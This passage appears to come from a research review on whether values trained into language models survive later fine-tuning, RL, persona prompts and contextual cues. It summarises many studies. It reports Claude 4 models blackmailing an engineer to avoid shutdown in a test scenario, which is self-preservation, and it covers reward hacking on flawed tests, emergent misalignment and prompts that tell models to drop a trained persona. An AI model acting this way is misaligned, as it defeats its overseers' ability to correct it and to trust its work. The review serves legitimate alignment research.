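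In most comparisons, what a model learned earlier in training survived better. However, the Llama that read documents had lost its lead after 5,000 unrelated examples, and Feng and colleagues' larger models showed no clear gain from early exposure with one collection of instructions. Models that learned earlier also usually received more training. The midtrained Qwen had an extra stage, and the Llama that read documents had 27 times as many relevant tokens. Only Feng and colleagues held the amount of training fixed, but they measured how well models predicted music text rather than whether they kept a preference. The stage of training probably matters for values too, but nobody has measured by how much.

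Short tests are risky because results can change with the amount of later training. Documents beat question-and-answer pairs for teaching compassion after 2,500 unrelated examples, but no longer did after 5,000. In the larger models of Feng and colleagues, however, the ranking of training recipes was already visible after 6% of the final stage and then held. A short test may be enough to choose between two recipes without showing how much of the behaviour will remain. All of these later stages were tiny by commercial standards.

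There is good evidence that replay helps install a behaviour without losing ability, but much weaker evidence that it protects that behaviour from later training. Repeating some of the value training during each later stage might work better, since the mixed Qwen model kept its philosophy while it trained on generic answers. Whoever does the later training would need to have the value data and want to use it.

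Most of these conditions apply to the Llama model from the utility control experiment, so its new preferences look vulnerable to later training. It learned them at the end of training, from about 10,000 questions with single-letter answers. Judging by the OLMo result, ordinary fine-tuning would probably first erase the answers that utility control had to change. The original model already agreed with the simulated assembly on 73% of the test questions, and those answers should be the hardest to change.

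## Values taught through documents before post-training

Utility control changes a model at the end of its training. Some developers try to teach values much earlier, before post-training, by adding documents about how AI systems behave to the model's training text. Researchers call this alignment midtraining when it happens between pretraining and post-training.

Teaching values through documents before post-training could be expected to work for two reasons. Fine-tuning examples can cover only a small share of the situations a model will face, and documents that describe a whole character might guide it in the rest. A value learned before post-training might also be harder to remove, because everything the model learns later builds on it. The animal compassion study gave some reason to doubt the second reason, since unrelated training erased the advantage of documents over question-and-answer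 pairs. In larger studies, the effects of documents often survive later training that agrees with them, and sometimes unrelated training, but a small number of contradictory examples can override them.

### Training on documents about well-behaved AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (*Alignment Pretraining*, 2026) tested whether models pick up their behaviour from what people write about AI. They trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. One model got this data unchanged. For the second, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and behaves well. The third got the same share of documents about AIs that behave badly, and for the fourth they filtered out most text about AI.

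The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. For 2,671 of the questions, the researchers had generated thousands of documents about similar situations. The other 1,503 had no matching documents.

The documents about good behaviour cut the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 9% on questions with matching documents. The rate also fell from 40% to 6% on questions without them, so the model had not just memorised answers. All four models then went through the same post-training: SFT on 2.15 million conversations and DPO on more than 250,000 pairs of answers. Under a prompt that asked for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained on the documents about good behaviour then chose the misaligned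 action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

Tice and colleagues also varied when they added the documents. The table shows how often models made misaligned choices on the questions with matching documents. The figures after post-training use the prompt "You are an AI assistant", which is close to the prompt used before post-training. Retention here is the gap between a model and the ordinary model after post-training, divided by the same gap before post-training.

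| When the model got the good documents | Synthetic tokens | Before post-training | After post-training | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 45% | 41% | n/a |
| Throughout pretraining and midtraining | 5.5 billion | 9% | 12% | 81% |
| In midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 6% | 20% | 54% |
| In a short stage after midtraining | 0.5 billion | 1% | 14% | 61% |

The model that trained on the documents throughout kept the most, but it also got 11 times as many of them. The two models that got 500 million tokens are a fairer test of timing, and there the later documents did slightly better. The difference between 54% and 61% means little, though, because each model had only one training run and the midtraining model's results varied a lot with the wording of the question.

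The model trained on documents about bad behaviour throughout training behaved better than the ordinary model, making 21% misaligned choices instead of 34% under the helpful, honest and harmless prompt. Models that got these documents only late in training behaved worse, at 42% to 43%. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target.

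### Harmless and harmful training afterwards

In an appendix, Tice and colleagues report one of the few direct checks for elasticity under harmless training. They trained the finished models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python exercises. Each model's rate of misaligned choices stayed close to its level after post-training, regardless of which documents it had started with, and the researchers report no sign of the rebound that Ji and colleagues had predicted.

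The models trained on good documents are a poor test of elasticity, because post-training had barely changed them and left little to reverse. The model trained on bad documents throughout is a better test. Post-training had lowered its rate from 51% to 27%, so if elasticity held, the rate should have risen again with later training, but it didn't. However, the later training was a mild test, because the models had already seen the multiple-choice questions in midtraining and SFT, and SFT also included Python exercises. A company that fine-tunes on its own unfamiliar data could get a different result.

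No pretraining mix consistently protected models against harmful fine-tuning. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their four models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports, and every model began to misbehave beyond the topic of its training, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment.

The study used no RL, and its models were too small to act as agents, so its main results come from choices between two written options. This is similar to the format used to fit utilities, but very different from how people use commercial models.

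### Anthropic's constitution documents

Anthropic has applied the same idea to much more capable models. In a test with a fictional scenario, its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations. Post-training might have rewarded such behaviour by mistake, it might have spread from training on other tasks, or safety training might have left a gap.

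They now think the gap in training coverage was mostly responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations without tools, whereas in the blackmail test the model reads emails and acts on its own. Under this explanation, the model falls back on habits from pretraining in situations its safety training didn't cover. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that it treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continues it by drawing on the many examples of AI behavior in science fiction.

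In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the story had a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude, though it still misbehaved fairly often as Claude. Safety training had apparently become attached to the Claude character. This supports the coverage account rather than elasticity, because the same model behaved differently under the two names with no further training in between. A developer could run the same check after utility control by refitting the utilities with a different name in the prompt.

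To change the model's expectations, Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on synthetic text, including both documents that discuss Claude's constitution (Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave) and fiction about AIs that act in line with it. They then used supervised fine-tuning on general conversations to turn it into an assistant. A large collection that emphasized the stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the texts were unrelated to the test scenario. The rate was still falling when the collection reached 350 million tokens.

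Tice and colleagues found that fiction worked far less well than documents about specific high-stakes choices. Their stories included a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. They point out that stories devote many tokens to plot and scenery, and that a small model may be unable to apply a lesson from a low-stakes story to a high-stakes decision.

The blackmail result was measured after SFT, so Kutasov and colleagues ran a separate experiment on whether the benefit lasts through RL. They prepared four versions of a model in the class of Claude Haiku, Anthropic's smaller line:

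- SFT on general chat and agentic data, without constitution documents
- constitution documents, then the same general SFT
- constitution documents, then high-quality SFT on harmlessness
- constitution documents, then SFT on questions about the model's values and beliefs

All four versions then went through the same RL, on environments that reward harmless behaviour. During the run, the researchers tested them on scenarios like the blackmail test, on questions about the constitution, and in an automated assessment where other models probe for bad behaviour. The versions that started out more aligned stayed ahead on all three, behaving admirably more often as well as misbehaving less.

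This is good evidence that RL did not erase the differences. Kutasov and colleagues chose harmlessness environments because they were the most likely to reduce misalignment, which gave the version without documents a fair chance to catch up. But this was an easy test of durability, because the RL rewarded much the same values the documents had taught. The researchers say they don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that encourage cheating.

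Outside readers can check little of this because the models and the production RL environments are private. The post explains how Claude wrote the documents and includes several of the prompts, but nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the run or replace the harmlessness rewards with neutral or opposing ones.

Kutasov and colleagues also report that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test. This result can't be attributed to the documents, because Anthropic changed its documents, SFT data and RL environments over the same period, and had trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 directly on scenarios resembling the test. The test had also been public since 2025, so newer models may recognise it. The controlled experiments avoid this last problem because they used models whose pretraining had finished before Anthropic published the scenario.

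### OpenAI's test with reasoning training

In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), OpenAI researchers tested the documents of Tice and colleagues on a model the size of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. They trained one model on about 340 million tokens of documents about good behaviour, another on the same amount about bad behaviour, and a third without the documents. All three then went through SFT and RL on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks. The researchers left out safety training so that it could not mask or add to the documents' effect.

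On the original multiple-choice questions, the models still ranked in the expected order, with the one trained on good documents first and the one trained on bad documents last. The differences were smaller than Tice and colleagues had found, and all three models chose the aligned action far more often.

The order did not hold in conversation, where the models trained on good and bad documents scored about the same on five of seven tests. The model trained on good documents behaved better in a blackmail scenario, but the one trained on bad documents scored better on a benchmark of concern for human well-being. In agentic tests, which included impossible coding tasks that create an incentive to cheat, the three models did not differ significantly on average.

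OpenAI's conclusion that the effects "tend to disappear" after reasoning training is too strong for the multiple-choice questions, where a gap remained. It may also be wrong for the agentic tests, because the documents describe an AI's choices in prose and may never have affected how the model acts in a coding environment. Distinguishing a lost effect from one that never existed would require agentic scores from just after midtraining, which are hard to obtain because a model without post-training can barely do the tasks.

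On the chat tests, the model behaved at least as well with either set of documents as with none. OpenAI tentatively suggests that both kinds make questions of alignment more salient, which helps the model learn good behaviour during RL. This fits the odd result with bad documents in the smaller models. But if documents mainly draw attention to a topic, a set that favours the kayak and a set that favours the horse might have similar effects, which would be a problem for anyone who wants to install a specific preference.

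### The Charter and Coin experiments

*Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested such documents against later examples of a rival motive, which neither company did. The study used an invented world where AI clerks assign trading crews to voyages. A clerk can follow a charter or pick the cheapest crew, and the researchers call these motives Charter and Coin. The charter ranks crews by criteria such as skill, specialty and how long they have waited for work, and never mentions price.

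The researchers trained the base version of GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about clerks who follow the Charter (apparently four passes through a collection of 47.5 million tokens). They then trained it to follow general instructions, and finally used supervised fine-tuning on 8,192 example assignments. In these examples, the Charter's choice was also the cheapest crew, so the model could learn the task from them but not which motive to follow. In tests where the Charter and cost favored different crews, the model followed the Charter 90% of the time.

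The researchers then repeated the last stage with 164 of the 8,192 examples changed so that the motives conflicted and the example answer was the cheapest crew. Charter choices fell from 90% to 13%.

| Documents in midtraining | All examples ambiguous | 164 examples favour Coin | 164 examples favour Charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter, 190 million tokens | 90% | 13% | 92% |
| Charter, 1 billion tokens | 89% | 17% | 94% |
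| Unrelated text | 37% | 5% | 77% |
| Coin, 190 million tokens | 5% | 0% | 38% |

The figures are the share of Charter choices, and using more than five times as many Charter tokens changed them little. The row for unrelated text shows that the 164 examples had a large effect on any model. Compared with that control, the Charter documents raised the share by 53 percentage points after ambiguous examples and 8 points after conflicting ones, so 15% of the effect remained. But differences in percentage points look smaller when the shares are near zero. The documents multiplied the odds of a Charter choice by about 15 after ambiguous examples and by nearly 3 after conflicting ones. Some of the effect of midtraining survived the conflicting data, although the paper's abstract says that the data "erases" it.

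Baines and colleagues also describe the reversal as working in both directions, but their full results are less symmetrical. After 164 Charter examples, the model with Coin documents still chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time and the Charter's crew 38% of the time.

The rule "pick the cheapest crew" fits all 8,192 answers, while the Charter fails on 164 of them, or 2%. The other 98% fit both rules, so they contain no information about the motive. The experiment therefore shows that documents count for little against direct evidence. It is weaker evidence of how much contradiction a well-practised value can withstand, because the model had hardly practised this one. Before the last stage, it chose the Charter's crew only 33% of the time, and many of its answers were unusable. A more direct test of persistence would start with the model that follows the Charter 90% of the time and then train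 it on conflicting examples.

The documents had less effect after RL than after SFT, even when the training didn't conflict with them. The researchers needed a model that could reason, so they trained the base version of Google's Gemma-4-26B on the documents and added the resulting weight changes to Google's finished assistant. After SFT on ambiguous assignments, the paper reports a 34% advantage for the Charter documents over the control, although its full table implies about 20 points. After RL with GRPO on ambiguous assignments, without written reasoning, the advantage was 8%, and both models preferred the cheapest crew.

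A likely reason is that GRPO reinforces answers the model already gives, as in the opinion experiments of Liu and colleagues. Before GRPO, the model trained on Charter documents chose the cheapest crew slightly more often than the Charter's choice (32% to 26%). Looking for the lowest price earns full reward on ambiguous assignments, so GRPO doesn't correct this habit. But SFT examples don't correct it either, so this can't be the whole explanation.

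When the model reasoned in writing, the Charter documents gave it a moderate advantage before RL, and this advantage shrank slightly over 256 training steps. In its reasoning, the model often used Charter rules to narrow down the crews, sometimes in phrases that appeared only in the documents, before choosing the cheapest one. Baines and colleagues could not tell whether the model had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

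### Stated values and actions

The 164 conflicting examples changed what the model did but had little effect on how it answered questions in ordinary conversation. Baines and colleagues asked the 90% model and the 13% model the same questions. The two models knew the Charter's clauses about equally well, and both recited them when asked how they would choose a crew. Both also applied its rules to unrelated problems, such as breaking a tie between two nurses, and were about equally likely to favour following rules over making a profit. A developer relying on these conversations would have concluded that the value was intact.

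In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) found a wider gap. They studied reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Models that learn to do this in RL can become broadly misaligned, perhaps because they associate cheating with being a bad AI. To try to break that association in advance, Jose and Stastny trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on about 56,000 documents that present reward hacking as an acceptable way to help developers find flaws.

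The model seemed convinced by the documents. It spoke well of reward hacking, held to that view in debates and under hostile prompts, and approved of its own hacks. The researchers then used RL on coding problems with incorrect tests, which a model can pass only by cheating. The documents made the resulting misalignment worse. Runs with them ended with misalignment scores between 0.37 and 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for runs without them. Adding a few words to the RL prompt to permit the cheating did prevent the wider misalignment.

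In another experiment, Jose and Stastny used documents to link reward hacking with particular ethical stances, and models that learned to hack adopted those stances. They conclude that documents can create a new association but do not easily override an existing one. If they are right, utility control through documents would be hardest for preferences the model already holds, which are the ones developers most want to control. But new associations do not always last either, since the Charter was new to the models and 164 examples still overrode it.

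Anthropic's evidence looks more reassuring. Kutasov and colleagues compared models trained on different sets of constitution documents and found that models with better answers to open-ended questions about values tended to blackmail less. The two findings are compatible because the studies varied different things. Anthropic varied the documents but not the later training, so statements and actions improved together. Baines and colleagues varied only the later training, and only the actions changed. Stated values may therefore be a fair guide to how well the documents worked but a poor guide to how later training changed their effect.

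Even at Anthropic, models' answers about what Claude thinks did not fully match their answers about what they themselves think, and this gap was still present in Claude Opus 4.5.

Fitted utilities have the same problem. Choosing between "You receive a horse" and "You receive a kayak" is closer to making a statement than to taking an action, so a model could show high retention on such questions and still behave differently when carrying out a task.

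### Model size and the amount of training

In the Charter experiments, a model with 4 billion parameters was unaffected by any number of documents. After 50 million tokens and ambiguous examples, models with 12 and 27 billion parameters chose the Charter's crew 65% and 62% of the time. Size therefore mattered up to a point, but going from 12 to 27 billion parameters did not help, even though larger models might be expected to keep their values better because they learn more from the same documents.

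In the same paper, Baines and colleagues examined retention more closely using "Python 4", an invented dialect of Python with eight unusual rules. They taught models the rules through documents, then fine-tuned them on 1,024 examples, most of them programs that used only four of the rules. The table shows how often the models applied the other four. Models not trained on the documents almost never applied them.

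| Model | Tokens of documents | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 22 million | 48% | 9% | 19% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 56 million | 60% | 24% | 41% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 200 million | 75% | 50% | 66% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 40 million | 39% | 8% | 21% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 40 million | 49% | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 40 million | 41% | 11% | 26% |

In the top half of the table, larger models seem to forget less, but they also got more documents. The trend disappeared when every model got 40 million tokens. The figures are noisy because each model was run only once, but they suggest that much of the apparent benefit of size came from the extra documents.

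Preferences can also wash out when fine-tuning does not contradict them. The fine-tuning examples were consistent with the documents but covered only half of the rules, and training on them made models drop the other half. A customer could therefore weaken some of a model's installed preferences by fine-tuning it on tasks that use only the others.

O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, found no consistent benefit from model size either. They trained base models on documents in which AIs behave badly only in a "quarantine" mode, marked by an invented word. They then ran general SFT on 200,000 conversations that never mentioned the mode, and afterwards fine-tuned the models on harmful advice labelled with that word. Outside the mode, a 120-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers on 17% of broad tests, compared with 41% for a model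 trained with the same labels but without the documents. The documents' effect had therefore survived the general SFT and still limited what the model learned from the harmful examples. The result did not replicate reliably in models of 30 billion or 550 billion parameters from the same family, and prompts that resembled the harmful training brought back some of the bad behaviour.

### How far the results conflict

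Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from differences in the training that followed the documents. Anthropic's RL rewarded the taught values, and the effect lasted. OpenAI's RL was on mathematics and code, and little of the effect remained outside questions resembling the documents. In the Charter experiments, the later examples either left the motive open or contradicted it. The studies tested different questions, so their results don't necessarily conflict.

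The durability of values taught through documents also depends on the mix of later training data. Anthropic reports that Model Spec Midtraining followed by fine-tuning beat fine-tuning alone at every amount of data it tried. Baines and colleagues reran that method on Qwen2.5-32B with 2% of the fine-tuning answers reversed. Misalignment rose from 6% to 31% in the model trained on the documents, compared with 65% in a model without them. These documents gave far more resistance than the Charter documents did, probably because the other 98% of the answers supported the taught values instead of being neutral. Documents and examples that teach the same values seem to make each other harder to undo. Still, about 200 bad examples among nearly 10,000 did considerable damage, and so few are easy to miss.

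Realism is harder to weigh because the most realistic studies are also the least controlled. In the study by Tice and colleagues, models mostly chose between two written options, and the Charter world is fictional, so the documents didn't have to compete with real opinions. Anthropic and OpenAI used training much closer to what they use for products. But OpenAI tested only one type of document, which Tice and colleagues had written for a narrow experiment, and OpenAI's researchers stress that other documents might do better.

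The strongest positive results come from Anthropic, which has an interest in showing that its methods work, but Tice and colleagues, who are outside the large companies, also found lasting effects using public data. One of them, David Africa, also worked on the Charter experiments. Baines and colleagues warn that they had to rely on published recipes and that frontier developers probably have better ones. Anthropic is in the best position to test whether the effects of its own methods last, by adding a small share of conflicting rewards to the RL run it has already described.

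## System prompts, personas and adversarial prompts

Most people who use a language model never train it. They type a question, and the company behind the product often adds a system prompt, which is a block of instructions placed before the conversation. Users and companies can both tell the model to play a character, take a political side or ignore its usual habits. These instructions can override a fine-tuned preference for a while, but they can't erase it.

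### Obedience or loss

Developers want models to follow prompts. If a user asks a model to play a horse breeder and it picks a horse over a kayak, it has followed the prompt, and it would be wrong to call this a lost preference. This objection applies to almost every persona experiment.

A researcher can answer it by giving the same prompt to the original model. Suppose that training raised the share of kayak choices from 20% to 80%, and that the horse-breeder prompt cuts the trained model's share to 45%. More than half of the change seems to have gone. But the prompt also cuts the original model's share, from 20% to 5%. The gap between the two models was 60 points without the prompt and is 40 points with it, so two-thirds of the installed change is still there:

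Retention under a prompt = (trained model − original model, both with the prompt) / (trained model − original model, both without it)

A forceful prompt can push both the original and the trained model to 0%, which makes retention zero, but the override is temporary. It would be more worrying if a prompt unrelated to horses or kayaks, such as a request for a particular layout, left the original model at 20% but sent the trained model from 80% back to 20%. Obedience could not explain that drop, so the trained preference would have depended on the context all along.

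A model that speaks as a politician may state that politician's views without any change in what it chooses by default, when the prompt leaves the choice open. Choices with consequences, such as which of two tasks the model then carries out, are better evidence than stated rankings, because *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* found a gap between utilities and behaviour.

### Characters trained into the weights

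One way to test whether training changes a model's default is to train a character into it and then tell it to stop acting. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) did this in *Open Character Training* with three small assistants: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. They trained each on 11 characters in turn, including sarcastic, poetic, loving and malicious ones.

Each character starts as a handwritten list of about ten first-person statements. A larger model, GLM-4.5-Air, gets the list in its system prompt and answers a set of questions in character. The small model answers the same questions without the list, and DPO trains it to favour the larger model's answers over its own. The small model then writes 10,000 reflections on itself, such as an encyclopedia-style biography, and 2,000 conversations in which it plays both sides in character. The last step is SFT on these 12,000 texts.

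Maiya and colleagues measured the result with a forced choice, to avoid relying on the model's self-description. They gave the model a system prompt with two traits from a list of about 150, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and instructed it to adopt one without revealing which. The model then answered an ordinary user's question, and GLM-4.5-Air judged which trait it showed. They used 25,000 such answers to give each trait an Elo score, as in chess, where a 200-point lead implies a win rate of about 76%. Elo is closely related to the Bradley–Terry model, so these scores are closer to fitted utilities than the results of a personality questionnaire would be.

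The average correlation between the three models' trait rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training on the loving character. The spread of scores also widened, meaning the models had stronger preferences among traits. Traits opposed to the character fell in the rankings even though the written lists described only the desired behaviour. Some convergence is unsurprising, because one teacher supplied the in-character answers for all three models and was also the judge.

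In the adversarial test, the models answered 500 new questions, each with an added instruction to drop any role-play and respond as their real selves. The instruction had eight versions. A separate classifier predicted which of the 11 characters had produced each answer. The researchers scored the classifier with F1, which combines how often its predictions were right with how many of each character's answers it identified.

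| How the model got its character | Result when told to stop acting |
|---|---|
| System prompt | Often fell back to the ordinary helpful assistant |
| Activation steering | Much sturdier in Llama and Gemma, poor in Qwen |
| DPO on the teacher's answers | Better on average than prompting or steering |
| DPO, then SFT on the model's own texts | Highest average score |

Models given a persona through a system prompt returned to their default when told to stop acting, as a model that is only acting should. The trained models mostly stayed in character when given the same instruction, so training had changed their default.

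A second test started the conversation with an answer from the original model, and the trained model had to continue when the user asked for more. F1 was 0.79 for Llama, 0.66 for Qwen and 0.84 for Gemma after DPO alone, and 0.95, 0.86 and 0.95 after the full training. A few sentences of ordinary assistant text were therefore enough to bring back some ordinary assistant behaviour in the models trained only with DPO, without anyone asking for it. After utility control, a developer should worry about the same context effect on a larger scale.

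Character is easier to keep than a preference between outcomes, though, because much of it is tone. In an example from the paper, five trained versions of Llama all declined to say where to buy steroids, each in its own manner. A model could keep sounding loving while its choices returned to normal. Only three of the 11 characters directly concern values, but the scores average all 11. The added instructions also told the models to drop a character, not to adopt a rival one.

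### When resistance to a persona means little

A model may ignore a persona prompt because its values are firm or because it is bad at playing characters. Oh, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *PerMix-RLVR*, provide an illustration from mathematics. They trained one model on school arithmetic in several ways and tested it on harder problems under 16 personas, including scientists, people with different levels of education and people in various jobs. Their stability score is accuracy under the worst persona divided by accuracy under the best, so a model unaffected by personas scores 1. They also measured how consistently the model stayed in character on a role-playing test.

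| Further training | Worst persona | Best persona | Stability | Role-play score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6% | 46.0% | 0.619 | 3.19 |
| SFT | 30.3% | 37.2% | 0.805 | 2.53 |
| RL on checkable answers | 34.0% | 49.6% | 0.675 | 3.06 |
| The same RL under many personas | 41.0% | 48.6% | 0.818 | 3.41 |

SFT's stability score is nearly as high as the best method's, but most of the gain comes from lower accuracy under the best persona. The SFT model was also the worst at role-play. Judged by the stability score alone, this loss of ability would look like robustness. Liu and colleagues' opinion models may have resisted prompts for the same reason. A simple check is whether the model can adopt personas unrelated to the installed preference.

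The last row of the table is more encouraging. When Oh and colleagues put a randomly chosen persona in front of each training problem, the model became more stable and better at playing characters. Researchers could try the same with utility control by asking the preference questions under many personas. It is hard to say whether that would work, because a mathematics problem has one right answer whoever solves it, while a persona can reasonably change which outcome a model picks.

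### One set of weights, many sets of utilities

Prompted personas can rearrange a model's preferences almost completely. Gilg and colleagues fitted task utilities to Gemma-3-27B under an evil persona and found only a slight negative correlation with its default utilities, so the default ranking is nearly useless for predicting the evil persona's choices, even when reversed. Across the default assistant and six prompted personas, the correlations between pairs of utility sets ranged from −0.27 to 0.51.

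These characters also chose between tasks they would then carry out, so the shift goes beyond stated opinions. The model may still only be following the persona's description, since the prompt for the evil character lists the kinds of harm the character enjoys. Gilg and colleagues therefore examined the model's internals to see whether it actually represents the tasks as better and worse.

They started with the default assistant's utilities for thousands of tasks and fitted a linear probe, a formula that predicts a utility from the model's internal activations:

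predicted utility = w · x + b

Here x is the list of activations after the model has read a task, and w and b are fitted numbers. The list w can be read as a direction in activation space, and tasks further along it have higher predicted utility. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.867 in Gemma and 0.943 in Qwen-3.5-122B.

They then took 500 harmful requests and rewrote each as a benign request on the same topic. They filled in a compliant answer to each request and read the probe's score at the end of the answer. For the default assistant, harmful tasks scored 4.52 lower than benign ones on average. Under the evil persona, they scored 1.15 higher. For a comparison probe that used only a different model's representation of the text, the gap went from −3.23 to −1.01 without reversing, so wording alone is unlikely to explain the result. The gap reversed cleanly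 only in Gemma, while in Qwen it shrank without reversing.

The direction also affects what Gemma chooses. When the researchers added it to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other, the share of choices for the first task ranged from about 1% to about 99%, depending on the sign and strength of the intervention. This worked under all six personas, and it could make the evil character choose a helpful task. That suggests the direction doesn't only represent obedience to the persona prompt, since strengthening obedience should have made that character choose harmful tasks more often, whichever task the researchers boosted. The intervention had no comparable effect in Qwen.

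The idea that each model has one stable utility function is hard to defend at the level of choices. A set of fitted utilities describes a model under a particular prompt, and the usual default set describes the model with no persona prompt. The internal machinery appears to be partly shared across personas, because the default assistant's probe predicted every other character's utilities better than the default utilities did. The sharing is modest for the evil character, where the probe's correlation of 0.243 accounts for about 6% of the variation.

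Gilg and colleagues also looked for signs of a common personality underlying the model's personas. When a probe trained on one persona made errors about another, the errors resembled the preferences of the persona it was trained on much more than those of the default assistant. This is weak evidence against a simple account of reversion, in which every persona hides the same original preferences and the model returns to them when the persona breaks down. However, a linear probe could easily miss such preferences.

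The utility control results don't show whether training changes something that all personas draw on or only the default character. A persona prompt would start from the new preferences if the change were shared, but otherwise other characters would keep preferences that nobody had measured. Evidence from preferences trained into the weights is mixed. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe from the standard assistant beat the simple comparison for all 11 trained characters tested. But when researchers trained Qwen-3.5-122B to be a sadist on 1,485 examples, probes hardly transferred between it and the default assistant, with correlations of −0.10 and 0.05. The typical range among Gemma's prompted characters was 0.4 to 0.7. The researchers took this as a sign that fine-tuning installed preferences at least partly separate from the default ones, though the models, sizes and methods all differed.

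### Making a persona hard to call up

If old preferences can survive in personas that a prompt can elicit, a developer might try to remove those personas. In *LLM Persona Unlearning*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) tried to make a persona hard to elicit even when someone explicitly asks for it. They used six models and five unwanted personas (sycophantic, hallucinating, impolite, apathetic and evil), each paired with a desirable counterpart, such as respectful for impolite.

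Their method first runs the original model on the same questions under both the unwanted and the counterpart instructions. The average difference in activations gives a persona direction. Training then changes the weights so that the unwanted instruction no longer moves the model along this direction. For each question the main loss is

L_erase = max(0, s_target − s_counterpart + m)

where each s is the position along the direction just before the model starts to answer, and m is a safety margin. If the impolite instruction gives 7, the respectful one gives 2 and the margin is 1, the loss is 6. It reaches zero once the impolite instruction gives 1 or less. A second loss keeps the remaining part of the activations pointing the same way as under the counterpart instruction, so that the model still has a sensible answer to give.

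The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. A judge model scored how strongly each answer expressed the persona, and the researchers converted this into a forgetting score from 0 (the persona dominates) to 100 (no trace of it). In the column on repeated attempts, a second model tried five times per question to bring the persona back, and the score is based on its most successful attempt. General ability is an average over four standard tests.

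| Persona | Forgetting before | Forgetting after | After repeated attempts | General ability (68.7 before) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | 3.6 | 100 | 75.5 | 65.8 |
| Hallucinating | 13.1 | 93.6 | 70.5 | 63.9 |
| Impolite | 3.7 | 100 | 100 | 63.8 |
| Apathetic | 41.2 | 100 | 99.0 | 64.3 |
| Evil | 64.1 | 100 | 91.5 | 66.1 |

Suppression also mostly held over five-turn conversations. The sycophantic score fell from 99.5 to 95.0, and the hallucinating score fell to 86.5 before recovering to 92.0. Results varied more in other models. Gemma-4-31B reached only 52.8 on sycophancy, and removing apathy from Qwen3.8-27B lowered its general ability score from 70.0 to 58.9. Each result comes from one training run. For the three smaller models, the researchers also picked one of 12 settings for each persona, which may inflate the scores.

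An older unlearning method made Llama much less likely to reproduce its original impolite answers, but the forgetting score rose only from 5.3 to 8.5 because the model was still rude, in different words. Two other methods scored around 75 by breaking the model. Of 250 answers, the judge could assess only 19 from one and 3 from the other. A developer measuring whether preferences last after utility control could be misled in the same ways by checking whether the model still repeats particular old answers, or by dropping unusable answers before calculating retention.

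Persona unlearning deliberately makes a model less obedient to some prompts so that the change lasts. The counterpart persona mostly survived, which suggests that the method did not simply ruin the model's ability to role-play. But Li and colleagues tested resistance to prompts, not to later training. It is also unclear how they would write an instruction that elicits a ranking of 373 outcomes the way "be rude" elicits rudeness.

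### Old behaviour that returns with a cue

Some prompts bring back old behaviour without requesting it. In *Conditional misalignment*, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 to write insecure code, which also makes these models misbehave in unrelated conversations. They then trained the models on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest chat. After this training, they asked eight open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, with and without a system prompt requesting the answer as a Python string.

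After 10,000 corrective examples, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the plain questions. With the coding prompt, the rate was 0.41%, about ten times as high. The test used eight questions, with 100 answers per question in each of three training runs, so among 2,400 answers roughly ten were misaligned instead of one. They were concentrated in two of the questions. The corrective training had removed most of the misbehaviour even in the coding context. The paper calls the remainder "substantial", which fits those two questions better than the average.

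The effect was far larger when the researchers mixed good and bad examples in a single training set.

| Training | Plain questions | Questions with a related cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 good examples | Near 0% | 0.41% |
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code mixed with good chat | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% insecure code mixed with good chat | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | Near 0% | 7.1% |

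The mixed models learned both kinds of behaviour at once, so training never replaced one with the other. The model corrected afterwards is a closer match for utility control. Its effect is small, but it is the clearest case of a replaced disposition surviving in some contexts, because the usual explanations don't apply. Both tests used the same weights, with no training in between. The coding prompt only specified a format, so the model was not following a request to misbehave. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers under the same prompt.

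The researchers suggest that fine-tuning teaches a model both a general tendency and tendencies tied to features of the training examples. Corrective chat data reduces the general tendency but may leave the others in place. This fits the coverage account, in which old behaviour remains in contexts the new training did not cover. More corrective data of the same kind may not remove these tendencies. In DeepSeek-V3.1, some misbehaviour under the coding prompt remained after about 43,000 good examples.

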